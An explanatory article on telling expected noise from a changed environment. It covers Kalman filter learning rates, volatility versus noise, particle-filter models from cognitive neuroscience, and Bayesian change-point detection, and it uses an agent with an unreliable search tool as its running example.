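# Telling expected noise from a changed environment in an agent's uncertainty

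## What is the difference between expected noise and a changed environment?

Telling expected noise from a changed environment is an inference problem studied under different names in statistics, neuroscience and machine learning. It arises for any agent, meaning any person, animal or program that chooses actions and learns from the outcomes. Outcomes vary even when the environment stays the same, so a bad result may be noise, or it may be the first sign that the environment no longer works as the agent learned it did. The agent has to infer the cause from the outcomes it sees.

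Suppose an agent relies on a software tool, such as a search service, that has failed about one time in ten over several hundred calls, without any pattern. The tool has just failed twice in a row. If failures are independent, any given pair of calls has a 1 in 100 chance of both failing, and an agent that keeps calling will see its first double failure after 110 calls on average. If the two failures are chance, the agent should keep its plan and call again, since the next call has a 90% chance of success. If the tool has broken, more calls waste time, so the agent should find another route or report the fault, and stop using the old failure rate in its planning. *Risk, Unexpected Uncertainty, and Estimation Uncertainty* (Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts, 2011) draws the same contrast for people. Where outcomes merely vary, prediction errors are normal and should not affect learning, but where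 the environment can change abruptly, they are a reason to start learning afresh.

### The basic terms

*Known noise*, or stochasticity, is random variation in outcomes around a fixed underlying value, where the agent has learned or could learn the size of the variation. For the tool, the underlying value is a failure rate of 0.1. Even if the agent knew that rate exactly, it could not tell which call would fail. *Making predictions in a changing world*, a review of how learning adapts to change, gives the example of a bell curve, where an observer who knows the exact mean and variance still cannot predict the next draw.

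A *regime change* is a lasting change in the process that produces the outcomes, or in what the task requires. It can happen at a single moment, called a *change point*, as when the provider revokes the agent's access key and every later call fails. The number of steps since the last change point is the *run length*. A regime change can also happen over many steps, which is called *drift*, as when an overloaded server pushes the failure rate from 0.1 to 0.3 over a week. *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2023) gives the example of a robot whose motors begin to overheat after long use.

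*Volatility* is how fast or how often the underlying process changes. A tool that its provider rewrites every week is more volatile than one left unchanged for years. For abrupt changes, the usual measure is the *hazard rate*, the probability that a change point occurs at the next step. A tool that breaks once in 1,000 calls on average has a hazard rate of 0.001 per call. Agents can learn volatility too. *Different varieties of uncertainty in human decision-making* (Bland and Schaefer, 2012) gives the example of a diner who finds a favourite dish on eight visits out of ten, until a new chef cuts that to two. If the manager instead changes the menu several times a year, the diner can learn to expect changes without knowing when the next one will happen.

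The *prediction error* is the observed outcome minus the predicted one, and the *learning rate* is the fraction of that error by which the agent moves its estimate. Count a failure as 1 and a success as 0. If the agent estimates the tool's failure rate at 0.1, a failure gives a prediction error of 0.9 and a success gives −0.1. With a learning rate of 0.05, the agent raises its estimate to 0.145 after one failure and to about 0.19 after a second. With a learning rate of 0.5, it raises its estimate to 0.55 and then to 0.775, so it now expects the tool to fail more than three-quarters of the time. The lower rate is right if the failures were chance, but the higher rate is right if the tool has broken. Because no constant rate works in both cases, the models reviewed in *Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias* (Bruckner, Heekeren and Nassar, 2025) let the rate vary from one outcome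 to the next.

*Calibration* is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right. An agent that gives each tool call a 90% chance of success is well calibrated as long as nine calls in ten succeed. If the tool breaks and the agent keeps giving 90%, it becomes badly calibrated, although the agent itself has not changed.

### A broken tool and a changed task

The environment can change even if the tool does not. For example, a user who asked for the newest papers on a subject may now want the most cited ones. The search service still fails one time in ten, but results that counted as successes before no longer do.

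*Goal-oriented inference of environment from redundant observations* (2023) separates these cases formally, in a simulated task with a *transition rule* (which state follows from which action) and a *reward rule* (which states give reward). In one test environment, the transition rule stays fixed while the reward rule flips every 5,000 trials, so that a state that gave reward with probability p now gives it with probability 1 − p. In the other, the reward rule stays fixed and the transition rule alternates. The distinction determines how much of its old knowledge the agent can keep. If the task has changed, the agent still knows how the tool works and only has to relearn which results are rewarded. If the tool has broken, the agent still knows which results are rewarded but has to relearn how to reach them. An agent that tracks only its reward cannot tell the two changes apart, because in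 both cases an action that used to lead to reward no longer does.

When an agent is uncertain about what a user wants, it can often ask and learn what further observation would not reveal. In *Position*, a paper about language-model agents, Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) observe that an underspecified request can look irreducibly ambiguous even when a clarifying question would resolve it.

### Uncertainty from having seen little

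Now suppose the agent is new and has made only ten calls, with one failure. Its estimate is again 0.1, but with a standard error of about 0.09. An agent with 100 failures in 1,000 calls has the same estimate with a standard error of about 0.01. If the next two calls fail, the new agent's estimate rises to 0.25 (3 failures in 12 calls), while the experienced agent's stays at about 0.1. The new agent's jump is no evidence that the tool got worse, because the tool may have failed one time in four all along.

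*Estimation uncertainty* comes from having seen little data and shrinks with more. Bruckner and colleagues treat it as a property of the learner, whereas the variability of outcomes is a property of the environment. A customer who has tried a bakery's croissant once knows little about its average quality, even if the baker never changes anything.

All three sources appear together in the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a hidden quantity through noisy measurements. In the notation of Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning*, the learning rate is

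α = (w + v) / (w + v + s)

where w is estimation uncertainty (the variance of the agent's current belief), v is volatility (the variance that change adds at each step) and s is stochasticity (the variance of single outcomes around the true value). The formula suits a continuous measure, such as the tool's response time. With w = 1, v = 1 and s = 8, the agent should move its estimate by a fifth of each prediction error. Noisier outcomes, with s = 18, cut that to a tenth, while a faster-changing tool, with v = 7, raises it to a half.

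After each observation, the agent's remaining uncertainty is (1 − α)(w + v). In a world that never changes, v is zero, and both the uncertainty and the learning rate fall towards zero as data accumulate. If v is above zero, every step adds uncertainty, so the agent never finishes learning. The filter takes the true values of v and s as given, but an agent usually has to infer them from the outcomes.

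Abrupt change also increases estimation uncertainty. Bruckner and colleagues note that if the agent knew when the last change point occurred, its best estimate would be the average of the outcomes since then. Right after a change, that average rests on one or two outcomes, so an agent that has handled 1,000 calls is about as uncertain as a new one. Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts add a further difficulty, *structural uncertainty*, which means that the agent may not know that jumps are possible. If it doesn't, it has no reason to look for one.

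### How the vocabularies line up

Neuroscientists mostly speak of expected and unexpected uncertainty, following Angela Yu and Peter Dayan. Yu and Dayan also proposed that two brain chemicals, acetylcholine and norepinephrine, signal them. In the task behind the terms, as described by Bland and Schaefer, a person sees several coloured arrows, and one colour predicts where a light will appear. If that colour is right on 80% of trials, the known 20% of misses is *expected uncertainty*. If the predictive colour switches without notice, the run of failed predictions produces *unexpected uncertainty*.

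Machine learning researchers divide uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic. These terms became more popular after work by Yarin Gal and colleagues in 2016 and 2017, according to *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024). Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the distinction with a coin and a Swahili word in *Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in machine learning* (2021). Uncertainty about how a coin will land is *aleatoric* because studying the coin more won't help anyone predict the result. Someone who doesn't know whether "kichwa" means head or tail may be just as unsure, but their uncertainty is *epistemic* because they could resolve it with a dictionary.

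| Source of a bad outcome | Neuroscience | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Known noise | Expected uncertainty, or risk | Aleatoric uncertainty |
| Little data | Estimation uncertainty, or ambiguity | Epistemic uncertainty |
| Regime change | Unexpected uncertainty | No settled place; often "distribution shift" |

Usage is fairly consistent in the top row. *A nonlinear relationship between prediction errors and learning rates in human reinforcement-learning* lists "aleatoric uncertainty" as another name for expected uncertainty. Usage varies more in the middle row. *Uncertainty in perception and the Hierarchical Gaussian Filter* presents a model that learns about the world and its volatility together. The paper treats the learner's uncertainty about a hidden quantity as a form of expected uncertainty, whereas Bruckner and colleagues distinguish the two.

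The map fails in the bottom row because the standard account of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty assumes that the environment doesn't change. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe a learner whose uncertainty falls as data accumulate while the setting, including the probability distribution that generates the data, stays fixed. A regime change replaces that distribution. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, accordingly lists distribution shift as a further source of uncertainty beyond the two, and *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) adds a third category, "ontological" uncertainty, for doubt about whether the analyst's variables and model are adequate. Unexpected uncertainty does resemble epistemic uncertainty, since an agent that suspects a change lacks knowledge it could acquire, and *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* comes close to pairing them.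 It discusses how often an agent must see an unlikely course of events before concluding that the environment's dynamics have changed, and treats this as a matter of telling aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty.

In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) constructs a case in which a hidden bit affects outcomes only under conditions absent from the training data. Young proves that more training data of the same sort never reduces the uncertainty about that bit, while one observation under the new conditions removes it. In the tool example, the hidden bit is whether last night's update broke the tool, and the training data are the calls logged before the update, so even ten thousand of them can't show whether it did. If a sound tool fails one time in ten and a broken one nine times in ten, a single new call still leaves some uncertainty, but each test call multiplies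 Young's upper bound on the uncertainty that comes from not knowing the tool's state by 0.6. After ten calls the bound is below 0.01 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of information), while the true uncertainty started at about 0.37. Calling uncertainty "epistemic" therefore does not tell the agent which data would help. Young's construction also does not cover everything a working agent faces, because the hidden bit never changes, whereas a tool that passed its test this morning can break this afternoon.

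An agent can also mistake change for aleatoric uncertainty. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) shows that when a model omits a variable that affects the outcome, the variance it treats as noise includes both the true noise and the variance between the average outcomes for different values of that variable. Suppose the omitted variable is the tool's condition, and the tool is sound half the time, failing 10% of calls, and broken the other half, failing 90%. An agent that does not track the condition sees a 50% failure rate with a variance of 0.25. Only 0.09 of that is noise within a condition, and the other 0.16 comes from switching between conditions. The agent would wrongly treat that 0.16, nearly two thirds of the total, as irreducible. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) makes the general point that a richer model can explain what a simpler one must treat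 as noise.

Researchers disagree on how to measure epistemic uncertainty even when only two possibilities remain. Kirchhof and colleagues consider a learner that has narrowed an event's probability to either 0 or 1, much like an agent convinced that its tool now either always works or never works. The learner's epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means disagreement between the remaining hypotheses, but close to zero if it means how many hypotheses remain. An agent using the second measure would see little reason to test the tool, even though one call would show which hypothesis is true.

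### The two errors

An agent that must bet on the next call and can do nothing else needs to know only the chance of failure, whatever the source of the uncertainty. The source matters, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out, when the agent can postpone a decision or act to learn more. An agent with a tool can usually do both, and it can then go wrong in two ways.

| What happened | Agent concludes "noise" | Agent concludes "change" |
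|---|---|---|
| Two chance failures; the tool is sound | Correct: it calls again and keeps its plan | **Needless halting**: it drops a good tool, restarts the job or hands it over |
| The tool has broken | **Over-trust**: it keeps calling, or keeps planning on a 10% failure rate | Correct: it changes route or reports the fault |

In statistical monitoring, the conclusion in the upper right cell is called a *false alarm*, which means declaring a change that did not happen. Over-trust usually ends at some point, and the number of steps between the change and its detection is the *detection delay*. Psychologists who study choice call one behavioural form of over-trust *perseveration*, which means continuing to choose the option that was best before the change.

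False alarms also damage later judgments. *Methamphetamine-induced adaptation of learning rate dynamics depend on baseline performance* describes a study of human learning in which change points came every 30 to 35 trials, which participants did not know beforehand. According to the study, someone who mistakes much of the misleading feedback for change will struggle to estimate volatility correctly. Similarly, a tool user who has wrongly concluded two or three times that a tool broke will tend to see the next pair of failures as another breakage.

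The errors also differ in how easily experience corrects them. An agent that trusts a broken tool keeps calling it, and each further failure is evidence that the tool is broken. But an agent that abandons a working tool stops calling it, so it never sees the nine successes in ten that would have shown its mistake.

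## Why does the size of a surprise not settle the question?

Prediction errors grow both when outcomes become noisier and when the underlying value begins to move faster, so an agent cannot tell from the size of the errors which has happened. The difference matters because the agent should give each outcome less weight in the first case and more in the second.

### How the Kalman filter sets the learning rate

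The Kalman filter, whose learning rate appeared above, shows how the two influences combine. It tracks a value that drifts, such as the typical response time of the search service. Response time is a better example here than success or failure because, as Piray and Daw note of binary rewards, the average of such outcomes determines their variance, so the noise cannot vary independently of the average.

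Before each call, the agent has an estimate m of the typical response time. The call then takes a time o, and the agent moves its estimate by the fraction α of the prediction error:

new m = m + α(o − m)

α = (w + v) / (w + v + s)

As before, w is the variance of the agent's estimate, v is the variance that drift adds between calls, and s is the variance of a single call's noise.

The agent should expect prediction errors with a variance of w + v + s, where w + v comes from error in its estimate of the typical time and s comes from the noise of a single call. The learning rate is the estimate's share of that variance, (w + v) / (w + v + s), which is the only part a better estimate can remove. A larger v brings the learning rate closer to 1 because the old estimate is more likely to be out of date, while a larger s lowers it because a noisier call is weaker evidence of the typical time.

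If the volatility v and the noise s stay constant, the uncertainty w and the learning rate α settle at steady values, where each outcome removes as much uncertainty as the drift adds. The steady learning rate satisfies α²/(1 − α) = v/s, so it depends only on the ratio of volatility to noise.

Drift of this kind complicates neuroscientists' distinction between expected and unexpected uncertainty. According to Piray and Daw, in the most detailed version of Dayan and Yu's model, expected uncertainty includes everything in the ordinary Kalman filter, both volatility and noise, and unexpected uncertainty includes only sudden jumps beyond that. Later authors often use "expected uncertainty" as if it meant noise and "unexpected uncertainty" as if it meant volatility.

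### Two worlds with equally large surprises

Suppose the agent estimates that a call will take 500 milliseconds, and the next one takes 520. In world A, the typical time hardly changes, but individual calls vary a lot. In world B, the typical time changes quickly, and individual calls stay close to it.

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Volatility, v | 4 | 64 |
| Noise, s | 80 | 20 |
| Variance of the estimate after each call, w | 16 | 16 |
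| Variance of prediction errors, w + v + s | 100 | 100 |
| Best learning rate | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Correct new estimate after a 520 ms call | 504 | 516 |

In both worlds, prediction errors have a standard deviation of 10, so an error of 20 is equally unusual in each. The agent's uncertainty after the update is also the same. But the error should move the estimate by 4 in world A and by 16 in world B.

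Using the wrong rate is costly. For an agent that keeps its learning rate at α, the long-run variance of prediction errors is

s + (α²s + v) / (α(2 − α))

In world B, a learning rate of 0.2 doubles the variance of the prediction errors from 100 to 200, because the estimate lags behind the true value. In world A, a learning rate of 0.8 raises it from 100 to 137.5, because the estimate responds too strongly to noise. The variance of the estimate's own error grows by a larger factor, from 16 to 116 in world B and from 16 to 53.5 in world A, because prediction errors also include noise that no agent could avoid.

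These figures describe an agent that has been running for a while. An agent with no prior knowledge should start with a learning rate of 1 and lower it as outcomes arrive. *Exponentially weighted estimands and the exponential family* (2025) shows that the filter takes longest to settle when the drift is tiny relative to the noise. The learning rate comes within 0.01 of its final value on the second call in world B and on the ninth in world A.

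### The order of outcomes separates the worlds

A slow call caused by noise tells the agent nothing about the next call, which will probably be back near 500. If the call was slow because the typical time has risen, the next call will probably be slow too. The difference between successive outcomes captures this contrast. Each difference consists of the movement of the true value, plus the noise in the current outcome, minus the noise in the one before. Pollock, in *The Integrated Moving-Average Model IMA(1, 1)*, derives its statistics:

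variance of the differences = v + 2s

covariance of neighbouring differences = −s

covariance of differences further apart = 0

The covariance is negative because the same piece of noise enters one difference with a plus sign and the next with a minus sign. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives a correlation of −80/164, or about −0.49, in world A and −20/104, or about −0.19, in world B. The correlation ranges from −0.5, when all the variation is noise, to 0, when all of it is change.

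Pollock also shows how this correlation determines the best forecast, which is an average of past outcomes with weights that shrink by a constant factor at each step back. The formula gives the latest outcome a weight of 0.2 in world A and 0.8 in world B, which equal the Kalman filter's learning rates. Piray and Daw describe the same clue in the outcomes themselves, where volatility makes neighbouring outcomes more alike and noise makes them less alike.

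An agent can run a similar check on its own prediction errors. *Introduction to the Kalman Filter and Tuning its Statistics* (2015) describes Kailath's 1970 result that successive errors are uncorrelated if the agent uses the best learning rate and correlated otherwise. If an agent uses a learning rate of 0.2 in world B, the correlation between successive errors is 0.7, so it tends to err in the same direction several times in a row. If it uses 0.8 in world A, the correlation is about −0.38, and the errors tend to alternate in sign because each overcorrection produces the next error. Long runs of errors with the same sign therefore suggest that the learning rate is too low, and frequent alternation suggests that it is too high.

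Uncorrelated errors do not reveal v and s separately, however, because different pairs of values can lead to the same learning rate. With v = 8 and s = 160, the best rate is still 0.2 and the errors are still uncorrelated, but their variance is 200 instead of 100. The agent therefore needs the order of outcomes to find the ratio of v to s, and the size of the errors to find their scale.

### How much data the agent needs

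A single surprise cannot show how one call's time relates to the next. Suppose the agent knows that it is in world A or world B and thinks them equally likely. Before the 520 ms call, both worlds predict a time of 500 ms with a variance of 100, so the call is equally probable in each and the odds stay even. Their predictions differ only after that call, when world A predicts 504 ms for the next one and world B predicts 516 ms. A next call of 500 ms would be about 3.3 times as probable in world A, and one of 520 ms would be about 3.3 times as probable in world B. A call of 510 ms would be equally probable in both, so the odds would again stay even.

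As the agent makes more calls, evidence builds up faster on average if world B is real than if world A is. To reach odds of 20 to 1, the agent needs roughly 6 calls in world B but 16 in world A. World A takes longer because the agent can tell the worlds apart only by how well each predicts, and the wrong learning rate harms predictions less there.

An agent usually faces a harder problem, because v and s could have any values. A simple method based on Pollock's formulas estimates s as minus the covariance of neighbouring differences, and v as the variance of the differences plus twice that covariance. This works badly in world A. With 100 differences, the estimate of v has a standard error of about 23, although the true value is 4, and it is often negative, which is impossible for a variance. The drift is so slow that its effects show mainly over many steps, so comparing neighbours misses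 most of them. Maximum likelihood, which finds the values that make the entire sequence most probable, reduces the standard error to about 2.5.

Engineers have worked on this problem since the 1970s, because a filter with the wrong noise settings tracks poorly. In *Unobservable Systems*, Kost, Duník and colleagues (2025) combine measurements so that the unknown true value cancels out and only the two kinds of noise remain. Their method then finds the noise sizes that best match the variances and covariances of these combinations. Its estimates are unbiased and approach the true noise sizes as data accumulate. *Outlier-robust Autocovariance Least Square Estimation via Iteratively Reweighted Least Square* (2026) instead uses the way prediction errors correlate over time. Both approaches assume that the sizes of the two noises stay constant while the data are collected, which may not hold for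 an agent in a changing environment.

Even when noise is constant, the estimates can be badly wrong. In *State-space models’ dirty little secrets*, Auger-Méthé, Field and colleagues (2016) simulated 200 series of 100 observations at each of seven levels of true variation. They compared how well a fitted model tracked the hidden value when it was given the true settings and when it had to estimate them. Estimating the settings made the tracking error 50% larger in 29.6% of the simulations. The problem was worst where noise was much larger than real change, which is where a method for separating the two is most useful. In the problem cases they examined closely, the fitted noise was close to zero, so the model followed the observations and treated nearly all the noise as real movement.

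When Auger-Méthé and colleagues gave the model the true size of the noise, the share of bad cases fell to 5.0%. Using series of 500 observations reduced the problem but did not remove it. In their main simulations, the hidden value tended to return to zero. The problem was milder when the value drifted freely, as it does in worlds A and B.

The researchers had first noticed the problem in data on 15 polar bears. They wanted to separate each bear's own movement from the drift of the sea ice, which satellites measure with large errors. For three of the bears, the model estimated much smaller errors in the ice data than for the others, and some of the highest totals for distance travelled. An ecologist could have concluded that these three bears spent more energy, but the model had probably counted measurement error as walking.

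### Learning noise and volatility together

An agent that learns as it works cannot wait for a long record, and v and s may themselves change. Piray and Daw built a model that estimates both after every outcome. Exact calculation is not feasible, so they used a *particle filter*, which keeps many guesses at once and favours those that predict well. Each of their 100 guesses, or particles, consists of a value for v, a value for s and a Kalman filter that uses them. After each outcome, the model does the following:

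1. It changes every particle's v and s by a small random amount, since the true values may have moved.
2. It weights each particle by how probable the particle made the outcome, using a bell curve centred on that particle's m with variance w + v + s. If a few particles come to hold most of the weight, it replaces the unlikely ones with copies of the likely ones.
3. It updates m and w in every particle with the Kalman equations, and takes the weighted average over all particles as its estimate and learning rate.

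The model also needs more than one surprise to tell the two worlds apart, because the weights depend on v and s only through the total w + v + s. Particles set to worlds A and B with the same m and w therefore get equal weight after the 520 ms call. But the A particle's estimate then moves to 504 ms and the B particle's to 516 ms, so after the next outcome, the particle whose estimate was closer gets more weight.

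Either quantity can explain the same errors, so evidence for one makes the other less likely. Statisticians call this *explaining away*. If the agent learns that its network connection is unreliable, a slow response gives it less reason to think that the search service has changed. Explaining away also makes the inference hard to simplify. Piray and Daw had difficulty with a common shortcut that estimates unknown quantities as though they were independent, because explaining away depends on the link between them.

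They tested the model on simulated sequences with v at 0.5 or 1.5 and s at 1 or 3. A Kalman filter that knew these values would settle at the following learning rates:

| | s = 1 | s = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| v = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| v = 1.5 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

The model was not given the true volatility (v) or noise (s), but its estimates followed them across 10,000 simulations. Its learning rate rose with volatility and fell with noise, as it should.

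Two further simulations, based on classic animal experiments, show that the pattern of surprises matters. In one, a signal reliably predicted a mild shock until the shock failed to come on a few trials at the end of training. The model raised its estimate of volatility and learned faster afterwards. In the other, reward followed a signal on a random half of the trials throughout training. The model mostly raised its estimate of noise, and when the rewards stopped, it learned this more slowly than after training in which every trial was rewarded. Both simulations included unexpected omissions, but only in the first did they break a stable pattern.

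### What happens when a learner can represent only one cause

Piray and Daw then made two impaired versions of the model. One could not learn about noise and kept s constant, while the other could not learn about volatility and kept v constant. Fang and Piray (2026), in *Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology*, call such learners stochasticity-blind and volatility-blind, respectively.

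Suppose the search service starts with volatility v = 4 and noise s = 20, and all three learners below begin with the correct values. Then either the noise rises to 80 (world A) or the volatility rises to 64 (world B). Each blind learner adjusts the one quantity it can change until it fits the outcomes as well as possible. The table shows the learning rate each learner settles on.

| | At the start | Noise rises | Volatility rises |
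|---|---|---|---|
| Learns both | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Stochasticity-blind (s stays at 20) | 0.36 | **0.84** | 0.80 |
| Volatility-blind (v stays at 4) | 0.36 | 0.20 | **0.17** |

When the noise rises, the stochasticity-blind learner can explain its larger errors only as faster changes in the typical time. Its estimate of v rises from 4 to about 85, and it more than doubles its learning rate when it should nearly halve it. When volatility rises, the volatility-blind learner attributes its errors to noise. It raises its estimate of s from 20 to about 111 and becomes less responsive just when its estimate of the typical time is going out of date.

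Piray and Daw found the same reversals in their simulations. The version that could not learn about noise raised its learning rate as noise increased, and the version that could not learn about volatility lowered its learning rate as volatility increased. Fang and Piray treat this reversal as the sign of a blind learner, because someone who generally learned too fast or too slowly would still adjust in the right direction. The reversal occurs only if the learner can still adjust the other quantity. A learner that kept both v and s constant would not respond to either change.

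A stochasticity-blind learner can also appear to have a problem with volatility. In another simulation, rewards were stable in one block of trials and switched back and forth in another, and the damaged model assumed a tenth of the true noise variance. It overestimated volatility even in the stable block, so its learning rate was already high and rose little when the switching began. An experimenter who varied only volatility could easily conclude that the learner was insensitive to change, when it was actually overestimating change. Piray and Daw suggest that studies of anxious people have made this mistake.

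The volatility-blind model had the most trouble with a swap between two options when one had always paid and the other never had, although the very large errors should have made the change easy to spot. The intact model raised its learning rate after the swap, but the volatility-blind model attributed the errors to increased noise and lowered its rate. When the better option had paid only 60% of the time, the swap had little effect on either model's learning rate, because both already estimated a high level of noise.

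### Models that learn volatility but hold noise fixed

Many models of learning in changing environments estimate volatility but take the noise as given. The best known is the hierarchical Gaussian filter, which includes the Kalman filter as a special case, according to *TAPAS*, a paper on software for modelling behaviour. *Uncertainty in perception and the Hierarchical Gaussian Filter* describes it as a stack of drifting quantities, where each level determines how far the level below tends to move per step. The bottom level is the value the agent wants to know, such as the typical response time. The next level is that value's volatility, and further levels can represent how quickly the volatility changes. The size of the observation noise, however, is a fixed parameter.

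The volatile Kalman filter, which Piray and Daw introduced in *A simple model for learning in volatile environments* (2020), is a simpler model with two levels. It uses the Kalman equations and adds a rule for volatility:

new v = v + λ × (estimated squared movement of the true value − v)

Here λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the volatility estimate v changes. If the true value seems to have moved further than v predicts, the filter raises v.

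This works well when the noise is constant and the filter is given its size. In 1,000 simulations that met both conditions, the volatile Kalman filter's tracking error was only 2.7% larger than that of a near-exact particle filter. The hierarchical Gaussian filter, which uses a rougher approximation, had a 21.4% larger error on data generated from its own assumptions, and it failed in 82 of its 1,000 simulations because it produced a negative variance. Both filters can also handle abrupt switches, although their equations describe gradual drift.

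The weakness appears when the noise is larger than the filter assumes. The filter infers how far the true value has moved partly from how far its own estimate has moved, and noisy outcomes move the estimate too. Extra noise makes the estimate jump around more, so the filter raises v. This raises its learning rate, which makes the estimate jump around even more. v stops rising only when it is large enough to account for the extra errors, as with the stochasticity-blind learner in world A. For this reason, Piray and Daw group earlier volatility-only models with the stochasticity-blind version of their own model. Such models predict that people will learn faster when outcomes become noisier, but in experiments people learn more slowly.

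Piray and Daw noted in the 2020 paper that people and animals may often have to learn the size of the noise, and that tracking both quantities would be substantially harder. The software for the hierarchical Gaussian filter includes a variant that learns both, but they reported in 2021 that no published article had documented or tested it.

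## How does Bayesian change-point detection weigh noise against change?

The filters described so far suit a value that drifts. If a tool suddenly breaks, only the outcomes since the break help to predict the next call. In Bayesian change-point detection, the agent assigns a probability to every possible time of the last change. The calculation is easiest to follow when only two regimes are possible.

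### Two known regimes

Suppose that the search service fails 10% of calls while it is sound and 90% once it has broken, and that it never repairs itself. The hazard rate H is 0.01, and the agent is certain that the service was sound at the last call. After each new call, the agent updates the odds that the service has broken:

new odds = (old odds + H) / (1 − H) × P(outcome if broken) / P(outcome if sound)

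The first factor accounts for a possible break since the last call. The second compares how probable the outcome was under each regime, so a failure multiplies the odds by 9 and a success divides them by 9.

After one failure, the odds are 0.01/0.99 × 9, or about 0.09, a probability of 8%. A second failure in a row raises the probability to 48% and a third to 89%. If the next call succeeds, the probability falls back to 49%.

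If the service fails 40% of calls even when it is working properly, each failure multiplies the odds of breakage by only 2.25. After three failures in a row, the probability of breakage is about 16%, and it passes 89% only after eight.

The agent reacts to a failure of the more reliable service almost as quickly after ten thousand successes as after ten. After many successes, the probability of breakage settles at about 0.1%, but the hazard rate raises it to 1.1% before the next call.

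*Learning in Volatile Environments with the Bayes Factor Surprise* (Liakoni et al., 2019) bases its measure of surprise on a ratio like the one in the second factor. The ratio compares an outcome's probability under the agent's prior belief, which applies after a change, with its probability under the current belief. The paper shows that exact inference uses this ratio to balance forgetting old observations against combining them with new ones. An improbable outcome is therefore evidence of change only if it would have been more probable after a change.

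The update changes slightly if the service can also recover. *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments* gives the exact rule for two alternatives that can switch in either direction. The rule uses the logarithm of the odds, so evidence adds instead of multiplying. With a hazard rate of 0.01 in both directions, the odds before any call can never exceed 99 to 1, however many failures came before, because the service may have just recovered.

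### The run-length calculation

Usually the agent does not know in advance what a broken tool will do. Adams and MacKay gave an exact method for this case in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (2007). They assume that outcomes between change points are independent draws from one distribution, and that the distribution's parameters take new values at each change point, unrelated to the old ones.

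The agent keeps a list of possible run lengths. Each has a probability and a short summary of the outcomes since the change point it implies. For a tool that either works or fails, the summary is the number of calls and the number of failures. After each outcome, the agent does the following:

1. For every run length r, it calculates the predictive probability π(r), which is how probable the outcome was given only the last r outcomes.
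2. It calculates the *growth* branch, in which the regime continues: weight of r + 1 = P(r) × π(r) × (1 − H).
3. It calculates the *reset* branch, in which a change point follows the outcome: weight of 0 = the sum over all r of P(r) × π(r) × H.
4. It divides every weight by their total, so that they become probabilities.
5. It adds the outcome to the summary of each continuing run, and starts an empty summary for run length 0.
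6. It forecasts the next outcome under each run length and averages the forecasts, weighted by the probabilities.

H can depend on the run length. Adams and MacKay define this *hazard function* as the probability that a regime lasts exactly r steps, divided by the probability that it lasts at least r steps. If regimes last 100 steps on average and a regime's age doesn't affect its chance of ending, H is always 0.01. If a regime is equally likely to last any number of steps from 1 to 100, H starts at 0.01 and reaches 0.5 at the 99th step.

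In the reset branch, the latest outcome still belongs to the old run. With a constant hazard rate H, run length 0 therefore always has probability H. Evidence for a change appears one step later, when the old and new runs make different predictions.

Suppose an agent has made 20 calls in the current regime, with 2 failures. It assigns 99% probability to a run length of 20 and 1% to a change just now. If it considers all failure rates equally likely at the start of a regime, it predicts a failure with probability (failures + 1) / (calls + 2). This is 3/22, or about 14%, for the old run and 50% for a new one. The next call fails. Multiplying the probability of each run by its predicted chance of failure gives 0.99 × 0.136 = 0.135 for the old run and 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 for a new one. The probability that a change came before the failure is therefore 0.005 / (0.135 + 0.005), or about 4%.

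After two more failures, the list looks like this:

| Last change point | Run length | Probability | Forecast that the next call fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the 20 calls | 23 | 60.5% | 24% |
| Just before the three failures | 3 | 30.9% | 80% |
| After the first failure | 2 | 5.8% | 75% |
| After the second failure | 1 | 1.7% | 67% |
| After the third failure | 0 | 1.0% | 50% |

The averaged forecast is 45%. The agent can make this prediction without deciding whether the tool broke.

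Three failures gave 89% in the two-regime example but only 39% here. One reason is that the agent does not know what a broken tool looks like, so it must spread its expectations over all failure rates. The other is that 20 calls have not pinned down the old rate, so the failures also raise the old run's own forecast. A longer record helps with this second problem, as the probabilities of a change show:

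| Failures in a row | Both rates known | New rate unknown, 100 failures in 1,000 calls | New rate unknown, 2 failures in 20 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 5% | 4% |
| 2 | 48% | 28% | 15% |
| 3 | 89% | 74% | 39% |
| 4 | 99% | 96% | 68% |

By contrast, an agent that simply averaged all its outcomes would barely respond to a few failures after 1,000 calls.

Adams and MacKay demonstrated the method on three real data sets. In 4,050 magnetic measurements taken while drilling a well, the inferred run length dropped to zero where the average jumped, and these jumps reflect the layers of rock. The other two data sets were daily stock returns from 1972 to 1975 and the dates of British coal-mining disasters from 1851 to 1962. Adams and MacKay marked historical events on these plots, such as the 1973 oil embargo and an 1887 mining law. The demonstrations show plausible results but do not measure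 accuracy, because nobody knows the true change points in the stock or mining data.

### Memory, and other models inside the same calculation

The list gains one run length with every outcome, so the memory and time needed per step grow in proportion to the length of the record. Adams and MacKay suggest dropping the least likely run lengths at the tail of the list once their total probability is below a threshold such as 0.0001. The average length of the list then stays near the expected run length, about 100 entries for a hazard rate of 0.01, although in the worst case the list still grows with the data.

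*A Mixture of Delta-Rules Approximation to Bayesian Inference in Change-Point Problems* (Wilson, Nassar and Gold, 2013) reduces the list of possible run lengths to a few. For each one, the agent keeps a running estimate with a fixed learning rate, high for short runs and low for long ones. It weights the estimates by the probability of their run lengths. After a change, the weight shifts to the estimates with high learning rates, and during a stable period it shifts back to those with low ones. The approximation predicts about as well as the full method with much less computation. But each estimate puts too little weight on recent outcomes and too much on distant ones, because a fixed learning rate never discards an old outcome completely.

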